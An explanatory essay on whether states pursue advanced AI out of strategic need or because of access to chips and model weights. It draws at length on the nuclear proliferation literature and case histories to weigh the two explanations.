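# Why states pursue advanced AI: strategic need or access to compute and model weights

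## What does it mean for need or access to drive a state?

Governments pay for data centres, fund national language models, buy artificial intelligence (AI) services from foreign firms and equip their armed forces with AI software. One explanation is need, which means that a state feels threatened, wants wealth or standing, or fears depending on a foreign supplier. A competing explanation is that states adopt whatever AI they can get, and have gained access to chips, cloud services and models that can be copied.

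Whether need or access drives states matters most to a government considering export controls, which limit the sale of listed goods, such as advanced chips, to listed countries or buyers. If access drives states, keeping chips and finished models from them should reduce their effort, but if need does, the same restriction may only delay it. The restriction may even strengthen their motive, because a state that has just lost a supplier has learned the risk of depending on one.

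In June 2026 the United States Department of Commerce ordered the AI developer Anthropic to obtain licences before supplying its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from domestic ones, so it disabled the models for everyone, and businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) treats the episode as proof that a producing state can revoke access within days, and concludes that other states now have a strategic reason to build their own capability. A state can have this reason without acting on it.

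The same argument arose in nuclear policy decades earlier, and much thinking about AI borrows from it. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Several propose controlling advanced chips much as governments control fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium at the core of a bomb. The physicist Scott Kemp doubted that such controls would be enough even in the nuclear case. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) argued that nearly all states could build a basic gas centrifuge, a machine for enriching uranium, without foreign help. If he is right, controls on technology are inadequate and policy must again address states' motives, which MIT News, in its account of the study, described as security threats and status symbols.

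But the case for supply controls assumes that demand is widespread. As Jacques Hymans (2006) explained in *Theories of Nuclear Proliferation*, the traditional American view was that nuclear weapons are very valuable to states, so only strong controls on supply could prevent their rampant spread. On that view, nearly every state wants the bomb, and access determines which ones get it. Someone can therefore hold the access explanation while believing that motives are common.

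### The terms

Need, the demand side, is a state's reasons for wanting a capability: military threat, economic gain, status, domestic politics, or fear of depending on others. Access, the supply side, is how easily a state can obtain the technology, materials, skills, money, compute or model weights that the capability requires. Pursuit is a state's deliberate effort to gain a capability. A state is not pursuing a capability merely because it already has one, is exploring the option, or hosts someone else's equipment.

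Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI models, and specialised chips in data centres supply most of it. Model weights are the numbers that make up a finished model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a modern model as a network of connected nodes, where each connection has a strength, called its weight. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the mistakes the model makes on examples. Pre-training, the first stage and the one that uses the most compute, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Acquiring everything needed to develop a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

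Inference is running a trained model, such as when someone asks it to plan a trip. Anyone with the model's weights and enough chips can do this without repeating the training. Inference still takes compute, and newer models that reason at length before they answer take more. A state may therefore have the weights of a good model but too few chips to serve its ministries, or many chips but no model worth running on them.

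Developers also differ in what they release. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download. With a closed model, the weights stay on the developer's computers, and customers send questions to them. Distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's outputs, can still reproduce some of a closed model's abilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that distillation cannot directly advance the best models, since it needs an existing model to learn from, but that it can speed the spread of advanced abilities, even from closed models.

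A technology can spread within a country without the state pursuing it. Diffusion is the spread of a technology through trade, copying, publication and use, whether or not anyone intended it. Proliferation is the spread of a weapon or dangerous capability to actors that did not have it. If half the offices in a country start using a foreign chatbot, AI has diffused there, even if the government has done nothing.

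### Five things called "pursuing AI"

News reports and official strategies use the phrase for activities that have little in common beyond the technology.

Using a foreign service is the least demanding option. A ministry or firm needs money, a network connection and the supplier's continued consent, and the June 2026 order showed that this consent can end overnight. The buyer may have an ordinary motive, such as cheaper translation or faster paperwork.

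Hosting data centres takes land, electricity, capital and a government willing to let chips in. The host gets investment and some legal control over the buildings, but the models inside may belong to a foreign company and serve foreign customers. States can also seek compute for status. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) interprets Canada's national compute strategy as a signal of capacity that presents the country as a recognised peer in the global market. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the United States and China control about ninety per cent of frontier computing power, so most other hosts start from very little.

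Adapting open-weight models means downloading the weights, training them further on local data and running the result on computers under national control. The resulting models are useful but somewhat behind the best. In July 2026, British and American government testers assessed Kimi K3, a very large open model from the Chinese firm Moonshot AI, on a simulated corporate network. Woodward and Rogoyski report that it got all the way through the network in only one of ten attempts, while the best closed models, run with safeguards switched off, succeeded 60 to 70 per cent of the time. India's programme combines this sort of local work with hosting. The IndiaAI Mission, worth about 1.14 billion dollars according to *Sovereign AI* (2025), provides state-backed compute alongside open tools that private firms build for the country's many languages.

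Woodward and Rogoyski cite figures in which the cost of training frontier models, those among the most capable at a given date, multiplies by between two and three and a half each year. If that rate held, a budget large enough for today's best model would cover between an eighth and a forty-third of the cost of the best model three years later. They therefore distinguish training at the leaders' pace, which they think only a handful of states can attempt, from the kinds of AI sovereignty within reach of most states, such as control over inference, deployment and data. Sovereign AI here means models, data centres or suppliers that a state can keep using if a foreign government or firm withdraws its own.

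A state may not need a frontier model to put AI into its military forces. It needs software that works on its equipment, officers who trust that software and usually a lot of procurement. Military use of AI is also hard to see from outside. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, argue that military and civilian AI are deeply integrated and often functionally identical. An observer cannot tell what a state's chips are for by counting them.

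A cause of one of these activities need not be a cause of another. Cheap cloud services may fully explain why one government uses foreign AI without explaining why another trains its own. A hostile neighbour may explain an army's interest in target recognition, even in a country with no large data centre. One activity can also replace another. A state with a dependable foreign service has less reason to train a model, so better access to the service can make it less likely to train one. Any claim that "access drives AI" therefore has to specify which activity is meant.

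### Willingness and opportunity

Political scientists distinguish between willingness and opportunity. A state is willing when it has enough reason to act, and has the opportunity when it is in a position to do so; it needs both to act. This distinction appears throughout the literature on nuclear weapons. In his review, *The Causes of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2011), Scott Sagan treats the spread of technical capability and the demand for weapons separately, and concedes that scholars still lack robust knowledge of how civilian nuclear programmes relate to the acquisition of weapons.

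In *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation*, Monteiro and Debs define willingness as a grave security threat against which no ally offers reliable protection. They define opportunity as high power relative to one's adversaries or the protection of a powerful ally. Opportunity in this sense is roughly a state's ability to get through the years of building a bomb without an enemy stopping it, rather than its access to the technology. An alliance can therefore affect both conditions, because a weak state needs a strong ally to have the opportunity but lacks the willingness if that ally reliably protects it. Need and access are also hard to separate in many AI cases, since a foreign supplier may be both the source of a state's chips and the thing it is afraid of depending on.

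Access to chips is a necessary condition for training a frontier model, but it doesn't explain why a state wants one. It can still explain which states act and when. If two states want a model equally and only one can get the chips, access explains the difference between them.

### A decision rule

In a simple expected-value model, a state pursues advanced AI if p × V is greater than C, where p is the probability that its effort succeeds, V is the value it places on success and C is the cost of trying. Need mainly raises V, while good access raises p and lowers C.

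These numbers are invented. Suppose V is 100 for a threatened state and 10 for a safe one. With poor access, p is 0.2 and C is 15; with good access, p is 0.8 and C is 5. Each entry is p × V − C, and a state acts when it is above zero.

| | Poor access | Good access | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threatened state (V = 100) | 5 | 75 | 70 |
| Safe state (V = 10) | −13 | 3 | 16 |

Either need or access can determine whether a state pursues advanced AI. When access is poor, a threatened state pursues it and a safe one does not, so need makes the difference. If access then improves, the safe state pursues it too, and the cause is access because the threat it faces has not grown.

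Better access is nonetheless worth far more to the threatened state, 70 against 16. Because p multiplies V, a higher chance of success matters in proportion to how much a state wants to succeed. In these numbers, the improvement is worth 0.6 × V, plus the 10 saved on cost. Where V is zero, the state saves the 10 but still does not act, because the result rises only from −15 to −5 and no cut in cost could make it positive.

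Rearranging the rule shows that a state must value success at C divided by p before it will act. That threshold is 75 with poor access and 6.25 with good access. At least in this toy case, states above 75 act even with poor access, states below 6.25 stay out even with good access, and access determines whether the states in between act. The dispute about what drives states is therefore partly about how many of them are in that middle band, and for which of the five activities.

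One weakness of the rule is that V is what leaders believe success is worth, and they may be wrong. Karl Mueller, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, stresses that leaders' beliefs about advanced AI shape stability regardless of what the technology can do. The rule also treats a state as a single calculating actor. Tanya Ogilvie-White (1996), in *Is There a Theory of Nuclear Proliferation?*, objected to that assumption in nuclear theory because it leaves out domestic politics and the organisations inside the state. An analyst can include these factors in V, but must have evidence of need other than the pursuit itself. If the analyst infers a high V from the fact that a state pursued the technology, need will explain every case, including those in which it played no part.

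The three quantities are not independent. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* describes AI companies that have helped shape governments' priorities and now sell those governments sovereignty as a service. Such a company lowers C and raises V at the same time. Restricting a state's access can also raise V. A state with V at 70 pursues advanced AI under good access and gives up under poor access, where the result is −1. But if the loss of access frightens the government enough to raise V to 80, the result is 1 and the state continues.

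### What each explanation predicts

In its purest form, the access explanation predicts that each country will produce nuclear weapons as soon as it is technically able to, a view Ogilvie-White calls technological determinism. That reasoning lay behind President Kennedy's warning in the early 1960s that the United States might face 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s. Stephen Meyer (1984), in *The Dynamics of Nuclear Proliferation*, tested the idea statistically and rejected it for nuclear weapons. Applied to AI, it implies that efforts should begin soon after chips get cheaper or a good model becomes available for download, and at about the same time in states whose security differs widely. If need is the driver, efforts should follow a new threat, a rival's advance or the loss of a supplier, and a state may leave an available technology alone for years. Need and access can also increase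 at the same time, as when a rival publishes a strong open-weight model, which lowers everyone's costs and shows that the rival is ahead.

The two explanations also predict that different states will pursue advanced AI. If access drives pursuit, it should be most common among states with money, electricity, engineers and friendly suppliers, whether or not they face threats. The need explanation predicts pursuit by states with dangerous neighbours, large ambitions or an uncomfortable dependence on others, including some that can hardly afford to try. A rich state with a powerful rival fits both explanations, so it does little to show which is right. Threatened states with little compute and safe states with a lot of it are much more informative.

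When a supplier cuts access, a state that was acting mainly because it had access is likely to shrink its effort or fall back on something less demanding, such as adapting a published model. A state acting from need is likely to look for other routes, including domestic chips, other sellers, smuggling and distillation, and to reach its goal later. The effect also depends on what the supplier withholds. Withholding chips lowers p and raises C for a state that wants to train a model. Withholding a finished service leaves p and C for training largely unchanged but raises V, because the value of a state's own model depends on how good and how safe the alternative is.

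If access drives states, threatened and safe states should both accept an offer of it. If need drives them, some states will decline, and a threatened state may accept but keep building its own AI, since the provider can withdraw the offer. A guarantee of continued access could lead a state to build less if the state trusted it. Woodward and Rogoyski put negotiating such guarantees first in their recommended strategy for states without a frontier developer.

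Budgets are a poor guide to whether need or access drives a state. A state that spends more after a cut in its access to compute or model weights may want AI more than before, or it may be paying more for something it used to buy cheaply from abroad.

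## What made states seek nuclear weapons?

Nuclear weapons provide the longest record for testing whether states act on need or on access. Debs and Monteiro (2016), in *Nuclear Politics*, count ten states that have built them: the nine that have them today and South Africa, which dismantled its arsenal. More than a dozen others ran nuclear programmes with a military side but stopped before they had a weapon. Sagan (1996), in *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?*, cites a mid-1990s estimate that about thirty countries had the industry and expertise to build a bomb in a crash programme. They had latent capacity, meaning the skills, industry and materials that would let a state build a weapon it has not decided to build.

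Access cannot fully explain why states sought the bomb if most of those that could build it have not. It may still have determined which of the states that wanted the bomb pursued it, and how long they took. Sagan compared three explanations for why states want the bomb, which he called the security, domestic politics and norms models.

### Security

Under the security model, states build nuclear weapons to protect themselves from foreign threats, above all nuclear ones. When a rival gets the bomb, a strong state builds its own and a weak state looks for a nuclear-armed ally. The ally's promise of protection is always somewhat doubtful, because keeping it could bring a nuclear attack on the ally itself.

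On this view, each state that sought the bomb gave its rivals a reason to seek it too. During the Second World War, the United States, Britain, Germany, the Soviet Union and Japan all worked on it, each afraid that another would build it first. Sagan notes that the United States succeeded first because it invested more and made better technical and organisational choices, not because it wanted the bomb more. The Soviet Union then built its own in response to the American bomb, and Britain and France built theirs in response to the Soviet threat. China sought the bomb because it had faced American nuclear threats in the 1950s and could not rely on Moscow. India fought a war with China in 1962, saw it test a bomb in 1964 and tested its own device in 1974. This left Pakistan facing a stronger neighbour with nuclear technology.

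The same model can explain why states give up the bomb. President F. W. de Klerk told South Africa's parliament in 1993 that the country had needed a deterrent because of Soviet expansion in the region and Cuban forces in Angola from 1975. In 1991 South Africa destroyed the six weapons it had built, after a ceasefire in Angola, an agreement on independence for Namibia and the end of the Cold War.

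Sagan argues that scholars too often start from a decision to build the bomb and work backwards to the threat that "must" have caused it. Evidence for such a threat is easy to find, because leaders like to say that their choices served the national interest and most states can point to a threat of some kind. He therefore looked at how governments had actually made their decisions.

### Domestic politics

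Nuclear laboratories, parts of the armed forces and politicians may all gain from a weapons programme, whether or not it makes the country safer. In the domestic politics model, a programme goes ahead when these groups form a coalition strong enough to control the decision. They can use foreign threats to argue for a programme they already want.

India is Sagan's main example. If China's test had convinced Indian leaders that they needed a deterrent, they should have rushed to build one or sought protection from a nuclear power, and they did neither consistently. American intelligence estimated in 1963 that India could test a weapon within four or five years, but India took eleven. Prime Minister Lal Bahadur Shastri opposed an arsenal, partly because of the cost. Homi Bhabha, who headed the Atomic Energy Commission, claimed that India could have a bomb in 18 months and fifty for less than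 21 million dollars, a figure that left out the reactors and the plants for separating plutonium. Shastri agreed to a secret project on a "peaceful" nuclear explosive. Bhabha's successor stopped it. After he died in 1971, the commission's scientists took the idea to Prime Minister Indira Gandhi.

Nobody knows why Gandhi approved the test. She asked no questions at the crucial meetings and never explained her decision, so Sagan infers a domestic motive from how she made it. She consulted only a few advisers and scientists. The defence minister learned of the test ten days beforehand and the foreign minister 48 hours before, and nobody asked the armed services how nuclear weapons would affect their war plans. Her government was struggling with a recession, riots and a rail strike. Public support for her rose by a third in the month after the test, although the Indian polling institute that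 measured it also credited her handling of the strike. Sagan accepts that none of this proves a domestic motive, but he considers it better evidence than anyone has offered for the security explanation.

Need and access are also hard to separate in India's case, because the same scientists both gave the country the ability to build a nuclear device and lobbied the government for one.

The timeline of South Africa's nuclear programme does not fit de Klerk's account very well either. Research on nuclear explosives began in 1971 with the approval of the minister of mines. Scientists secretly tested a non-nuclear scale model in May 1974, and the prime minister approved a small number of devices later that year, well before Cuban troops intervened in Angola in October 1975. The scientists said that the devices were originally for mining. The first one was too big for an aircraft to deliver, which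 suggests that it was not built for the air force. De Klerk asked for a report on dismantling the weapons immediately after his election in September 1989, two months before the Berlin Wall fell, and his government burned the programme's records before revealing that it had existed. Sagan suspects that the government feared leaving the bomb to the African National Congress, which opposed white rule.

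Debs and Monteiro say the threat to South Africa began in 1974, when pro-Soviet regimes rose in Angola and Mozambique. They also stress that South Africa had no weapon until 1979, by which time it could not count on American support. Each account may be right about a different stage. The nuclear and mining industries could have started the programme, and the government could have finished it because of the threat.

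### Norms and status

In Sagan's norms model, nuclear weapons are symbols of what a modern or important state should have. Sagan compares them to national airlines. Malawi and Nepal set up airlines because their leaders believed that a modern state has one, not because airlines were a cheap way to travel.

France is Sagan's main example of a state that built the bomb for status. It started secret weapons research in December 1954 and funded a prototype in May 1955, before the Suez crisis of 1956. The usual security account treats that crisis as the turning point, because American and Soviet pressure made France withdraw its forces from Egypt. But Britain already had nuclear weapons and had to withdraw too, so it is not obvious why French leaders would have thought a bomb could protect them from such pressure. West Germany, Italy, Sweden and several other European states also faced the Soviet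 Union and had reason to doubt American promises, yet none of them built a bomb. Sagan thinks France wanted to recover the rank it had lost in the war and was losing with its colonies. President Charles de Gaulle told President Eisenhower in 1959 that France wanted atomic weapons to make its defence and foreign policy independent.

Debs and Monteiro treat this desire for independence as a security motive, since France had strategic aims that its American ally did not share. The disagreement is partly about labels, because France supports the norms model only if independence is classed as a matter of status rather than security. The label matters less for the choice between need and access, because either way France had a reason for wanting the bomb that its neighbours lacked.

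Norms can also discourage possession. When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, Ukraine had more than 4,000 nuclear weapons on its territory. Some scholars argued that only these weapons could protect it from Russia, and support for keeping them rose in opinion polls from 18 per cent in May 1992 to as much as 45 per cent in the summer of 1993. Ukraine's parliament nonetheless voted in 1994 to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most of the world's states have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. The last weapons left Ukraine in 1996. Sagan argues that, because of the treaty, a new nuclear state in the 1990s would have been grouped with Iraq and North Korea, rather than with France and China as in the 1960s.

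The United States and its allies also threatened Ukraine with economic harm if it kept the weapons and offered it money to give them up, so it is impossible to tell from this case what the norm would have achieved alone. Because Ukraine had inherited its weapons, its decision is better evidence about why states keep the bomb than about why they try to build it.

Sagan concedes that the security model best explains the largest number of cases, including the Soviet Union, China, Israel and Pakistan, but he objects to using it for every case. *Examining Contending Explanatory Models of Nuclear Proliferation* argues in response that neither domestic politics nor norms can replace the security model, because security concerns also shape both.

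### Leaders' survival and identity

Etel Solingen, in *Nuclear Logics* (2007), traces nuclear choices to the economic strategy that keeps leaders in power. Leaders whose supporters depend on exports and foreign capital have more to lose from the isolation that a weapons programme can bring than leaders who rely on protected industries and the military. Sagan used an earlier version of her argument to explain why Argentina moved towards nuclear cooperation with Brazil in the 1980s, even though losing the Falklands War to nuclear-armed Britain in 1982 should have made the bomb more attractive. Both countries had new civilian governments supported by banks and exporters.

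Debs and Monteiro object that Egypt, Iraq and Libya had inward-looking governments but never built a bomb. However, all three had nuclear programmes with a military side. The objection therefore weakens Solingen's theory more as an explanation of which states get the bomb than of which states seek it.

In *The Psychology of Nuclear Proliferation* (2006), Hymans argues that leaders tend to want the bomb when they are proud nationalists who define their nation by its opposition to an outside enemy. Fear makes the threat seem larger and more urgent, and pride makes a home-built weapon attractive in itself. Debs and Monteiro ask where such ideas come from, since a leader's fear of enemies may reflect real threats. Still, Hymans's theory offers a reason why two leaders of the same country, facing the same neighbours, could choose differently.

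### Getting the bomb without being attacked

Debs and Monteiro return to security but add the reactions of other states. A state is willing to build the bomb only if the bomb's security benefit, B, exceeds the cost of the programme, K. Its opportunity to do so depends on its enemies, who can launch a preventive attack on the programme. They will hold back if their losses from attacking, W, would exceed their losses from letting the state have the bomb, L. In this simplified form, a state acquires nuclear weapons only if B > K and W > L.

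Opportunity here means safety from attack. A state that has to import nearly everything may have it because nobody dares attack, while one with uranium, reactors and excellent engineers may lack it if an enemy can destroy its facilities with little harm to itself. Poor access to materials can still reduce opportunity indirectly. Debs and Monteiro point out that delays caused by bad management leave a state exposed to attack for longer, and delays caused by a shortage of materials should have the same effect.

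Military strength affects the two conditions in opposite ways. A weak state would gain a lot from the bomb (B is high), but its enemies can attack it without losing much (W is low). A strong state is safer from attack but needs the bomb less. A state without an ally should therefore acquire nuclear weapons only if it is strong compared with its enemies and still faces a grave threat, as the Soviet Union did after 1945. Iraq had dangerous enemies but was too weak to deter them, and they used air strikes, sanctions and eventually an invasion to stop it from getting the bomb.

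According to Debs and Monteiro, no state has acquired the bomb without perceiving a serious threat, and no weak state has acquired it without a powerful protector. Brazil is a useful test because it had access and wanted prestige. It had plenty of uranium and by the 1980s had mastered the technology for making weapons-grade material, but it never built a weapon. The navy minister at the time, Admiral Maximiano da Fonseca, said that building one "would be stupid. We have no threats."

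How much these patterns show depends on how one identifies a threat. In their earlier article, Monteiro and Debs counted a country as an adversary if the state itself saw it as a direct threat that could warrant nuclear weapons, and they judged this mainly from histories of each case. Historians of a weapons programme are likely to look for the threat behind it, a habit Sagan criticised. Even so, Monteiro and Debs found no adversary that could explain Argentina's programme, and attributed it to a wish for autonomy and energy independence.

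### What the statistics show

Case studies can show why a particular government acted, but they are poor evidence of which causes matter across many countries. In *Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke (2007) tested several possible causes at once, using yearly data on countries from 1939 to 1992. They measured latent capacity to build nuclear weapons with a seven-part index of resources and skills, such as uranium deposits, electricity output and nuclear engineers. They also modelled weapons programmes separately from possession, so their results can show whether a factor leads states to seek weapons or helps them succeed.

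| Factor | Probability of a programme | Probability of possession among states with programmes |
|---|---|---|
| High latent capacity | Higher | Barely changes |
| Conventional military threat | Higher | Higher |
| Nuclear-armed ally | Hardly changes | Lower |
| Nuclear-armed rival | Lower | Lower |

States with high latent capacity were more likely to have a nuclear weapons programme, so access matters to whether states pursue the weapons. A conventional threat also made a state more likely to have a programme, and made states with programmes more likely to have the bomb.

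In these data, strategic need therefore matters throughout, while access matters mainly at the beginning. We can't tell from this which has the larger effect overall, because there is no common scale for comparing a threat with a rise in an index of engineers and uranium.

Latent capacity barely affects possession, which is odd because it consists of the skills and materials that a bomb requires. States that start programmes may already have enough of both that the remaining differences matter little. Or the programme may supply what the state lacked, by training people and building plants. Under either explanation, a state still needs engineers to build a bomb.

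The finding about nuclear-armed rivals fits poorly with the security model, in which a rival's bomb is the best reason to build one. Debs and Monteiro's theory suggests an explanation: a rival with nuclear weapons may also be better able to stop the programme, so the state wants the bomb more but has less chance of getting it. That might account for lower possession, and for lower pursuit if governments expect to fail. Even with this explanation, the finding does not support a simple chain reaction in which each state's bomb leads its rivals to build their own. China, India and Pakistan did build the bomb while facing nuclear-armed rivals, but on Jo and Gartzke's figures they are not typical.

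Jo and Gartzke also found a strong effect of status, which they measured by a state's standing as a major or regional power. This partly supports Sagan's reading of France, but a state's rank does not directly measure how much its leaders care about rank. Great powers also have wider interests and larger budgets, so part of the status effect may come from security or access.

Sonali Singh and Christopher Way (2004) had reached partly similar conclusions in *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation*. They distinguished between exploring, pursuing and acquiring nuclear weapons, and measured capacity through economic development and industry instead of nuclear skills. Development and external threats both raised the risk of proliferation, and a great power's security guarantee lowered it. Both studies found that need and access mattered, despite using different measures, so either result is less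 likely to be due to the choice of index. The studies differ more over allies, since Jo and Gartzke found that a nuclear-armed ally made little difference to whether a state had a programme.

Both studies are limited by the small number of cases. Although the data cover thousands of country-years, only ten states have built the bomb, and twenty years of one programme may reflect a single decision. The associations also do not establish the direction of causation. A government that is thinking about the bomb may look for uranium and train nuclear engineers, so a high score on the capacity index may partly reflect an earlier interest in weapons. Similarly, neighbours may become hostile after they discover a programme, so the threat may follow the programme rather than cause it.

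Access to nuclear technology can also appear to cause weapons programmes if researchers infer a programme from the equipment a state has, regardless of what its government intended. The list that Monteiro and Debs used dates the military side of Argentina's programme to 1968, when the country began operating a pilot plant for recovering plutonium from spent fuel. Monteiro and Debs themselves doubt that Argentina was trying to get the bomb. In 1973 it turned down a German reactor offer that included uranium enrichment technology and bought a Canadian reactor instead.

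### What allies change

In Debs and Monteiro's framework, an ally reduces a state's security benefit from nuclear weapons by protecting it, and also makes an attack on its nuclear facilities more dangerous for an enemy. A protected state pursues nuclear weapons when its ally is strong enough to shield the programme but the ally's commitments are too unreliable or too narrow to make the programme unnecessary.

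The ally can also use its protection as leverage. Taiwan wanted the bomb after the United States moved closer to China in the 1970s, but it was too weak to survive without American support, and Washington coerced it into stopping. Threats of abandonment work less well against a state strong enough to survive alone. Debs and Monteiro argue that to stop such a state, the ally has to offer it more protection, for example by stationing troops there. South Korea seriously considered acquiring the bomb when the United States announced it would reduce its commitments in Asia, but remained non-nuclear after Washington strengthened its guarantees.

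These cases may explain why Jo and Gartzke found that states with nuclear-armed allies are less likely to possess nuclear weapons, but about as likely as other states to have a nuclear weapons programme. Allies cannot always prevent a nervous state from starting a programme, but once they discover it they can threaten or reassure the state. Alliances may also seem to have little effect on programmes because states with dangerous enemies are the ones that seek allies. If a state began with twice the usual interest in nuclear weapons and an alliance halved it, the alliance would appear to have had no effect.

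Studies of which parts of an alliance discourage proliferation have produced mixed results. According to Debs and Monteiro, Reiter found in 2014 that American troops on a state's territory had no effect on its nuclear status, while American nuclear weapons based there made proliferation less likely. But Lanoszka's study of South Korea and Taiwan in the 1970s found that fear of American troop withdrawals was an important reason for their interest in the bomb. The two findings are compatible if states get used to the troops they have and respond mainly when they expect to lose them.

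### Pakistan, Sweden and Japan

Pakistan had a strong motive and poor access. India had defeated and split the country in 1971 and tested a nuclear device less than three years later. Pakistan had little relevant industry and needed technology from abroad. Its prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, said in 1974 that Pakistan would not risk its economic future on a nuclear programme if it could get the conventional arms it needed. He may have been bargaining with potential suppliers, but the remark fits the idea that the bomb's value depends on the alternatives.

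Pakistan built the bomb in the late 1980s, when it had some American protection but doubted that it would last. According to Debs and Monteiro, that protection kept a relatively weak state safe enough from attack to finish the work. Poor access to nuclear technology and materials helped prolong the effort but did not make the government give up.

Sweden was among the leaders in nuclear technology in the 1950s and seriously considered building a bomb. It was officially neutral but worried about a Soviet attack. Debs and Monteiro argue that it gave up the option when tensions in Europe eased and it realised that the United States would probably help in a war. Sweden still had the technical ability when it changed its mind, so a fall in need explains the decision better than a fall in access. It is harder to establish whether the need fell because tensions eased or because Sweden expected American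 help. Sweden had no formal American guarantee, so the claim that it trusted American protection rests on what its leaders privately believed.

Japan is an even clearer case of latent capacity without a bomb. It has an advanced civilian nuclear industry, but Debs and Monteiro attribute its restraint to limited foreign policy aims and firm American guarantees against the Soviet Union and later China. Its memory of Hiroshima and Nagasaki is another reason for restraint, so its case doesn't show how much is due to the alliance and how much to norms. Because Japan already has access to nuclear technology, it could build a bomb much faster than Pakistan did if it stopped trusting the United States and decided it wanted one, and other states would have less warning.

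## Did access to nuclear technology lead states to want the bomb?

Some scholars argue that having a nuclear industry like Japan's can make a government want the bomb. A country that bought reactors for electricity might come to want weapons it had not originally sought, and its supplier would have helped create that demand. Jo and Gartzke's finding that high latent capacity makes a weapons programme more likely fits this idea. But their index measures general resources, such as engineers and electricity, so it can't show whether foreign nuclear help had a separate effect.

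### Civilian help

Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, collected more than 2,000 agreements that pairs of countries signed between 1950 and 2000 to share nuclear technology, materials or know-how for peaceful purposes. Countries that received such help were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to acquire the bomb, especially if they faced security threats. This was true even of help that suppliers tend to consider harmless, such as training scientists or providing a research reactor. Fuhrmann concluded that "proliferation-proof" assistance does not exist.

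In *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy*, the 2008 dissertation behind the article, Fuhrmann explained how peaceful help might have this effect. Such help leaves a country with trained scientists and useful equipment, so a weapons programme costs less than it would from scratch. It also creates an organisation of nuclear officials and scientists who may gain from a decision to build a bomb.

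Much of the equipment has both civilian and military uses. Hospitals use machines called lithotripters to break up kidney stones, and the electronic switch that triggers them can also detonate a nuclear weapon. In 1998, while under a United Nations embargo that exempted medical equipment, Iraq bought several lithotripters and ordered 120 extra switches as "spare parts". Germany approved the export of the machines, but the extra switches never arrived.

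In the decision rule from the first section, equipment and training raise the probability of success, p, and lower the cost, C. Officials who persuade their leaders that the country needs a bomb raise the value of success, V. Fuhrmann's finding about threats also fits the rule, because under it better access is worth most to threatened states.

The association may exist partly because weapons programmes led to civilian nuclear help. In his dissertation, Fuhrmann found that states already pursuing nuclear weapons were more likely to receive civilian nuclear technology. He also found that suppliers favoured their allies and countries that shared their enemies. A country with dangerous enemies might therefore receive more help and have more reason to want a bomb, even if the help didn't make it want one. Fuhrmann reports that his results hold when he accounts for the influence of weapons programmes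 on civilian help, but that influence is hard to estimate from so few programmes.

Critics of the access explanation often point out that Germany and Japan could build nuclear weapons and never have. Fuhrmann answers that his argument is about probabilities, so it doesn't require every country with a civilian programme to try for a bomb.

In "Correspondence" (2010), Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues responded to Fuhrmann's article in the same journal. Unlike Fuhrmann, Matthew Kroenig, one of the four respondents, had found in earlier work that ordinary civilian aid did not make a state more likely to acquire the bomb, though help with the most sensitive technology did. Fuhrmann suspected that Kroenig's measure of civilian aid had hidden its effect.

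### Sensitive help

The hardest part of building a bomb is making the material at its core. Power reactors can run on uranium in which 2 to 3 per cent of the atoms are the isotope uranium-235, but a weapon normally needs at least 90 per cent. Enrichment plants raise that share. The alternative is plutonium, which forms inside a reactor. A reprocessing plant then separates it from the used fuel. Kroenig defines sensitive assistance as help building enrichment or reprocessing plants, a supply of weapons-grade material, or help designing and building the weapon.

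In *Importing the Bomb*, Kroenig (2009) argued that foreign help in building nuclear weapons lets a state copy working designs, learn from experienced engineers, save money and finish before other governments can stop it. In 1958 Israel had an atomic energy commission and one small research reactor. France then built it a large reactor and a reprocessing plant at Dimona, gave it a weapon design, trained its scientists and let Israeli observers attend French nuclear tests. Israel assembled its first weapon by 1967.

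China and Pakistan both received nuclear help before supplying it to other states. The Soviet Union gave China key parts for enrichment and reprocessing plants between 1958 and 1960, and China tested a bomb in 1964. In the 1980s China supplied Pakistan with highly enriched uranium, enrichment technology and a weapon design. Pakistan, through the scientist A. Q. Khan, then supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea.

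Nine countries acquired nuclear weapons between 1945 and 2000, and three of them, Israel, China and Pakistan, received sensitive nuclear assistance. Fuhrmann cites Kroenig's count of twelve recipients since 1950, so about a quarter of recipients had the bomb by 2000, a far higher share than among all other states. But the other six nuclear states acquired their weapons without such assistance, and most recipients did not get the bomb.

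Kroenig concludes that who has nuclear weapons is best explained by which states can get them, rather than which states want them. However, his evidence is mostly about whether states succeeded in getting them. Egypt asked the Soviet Union and then China for sensitive nuclear help in the 1960s, but both refused, and it never built a bomb. Poor access may well explain that failure, but it cannot explain why Egypt sought help in the first place.

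A state's need for the bomb can also affect its access to nuclear technology. Kroenig notes that Moscow helped China partly because it feared an American attack on the Chinese mainland after a crisis over Taiwan. The American threat therefore gave China both a reason to want the bomb and a supplier willing to help.

### Power reactors

In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), Nicholas Miller studied a narrower kind of access. He counted a country as having a nuclear energy programme if it was operating or building a reactor to generate electricity. This leaves out research reactors and countries that had only signed agreements.

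Twenty-eight states had a nuclear reactor programme between 1945 and 2009 and never pursued nuclear weapons. This total somewhat overstates the evidence against a link between access and wanting the bomb, because seven of the states inherited their reactors when a larger country broke up and four never finished building theirs. Still, the other seventeen include states with good reason to feel threatened, such as Finland, Japan and both Germanys.

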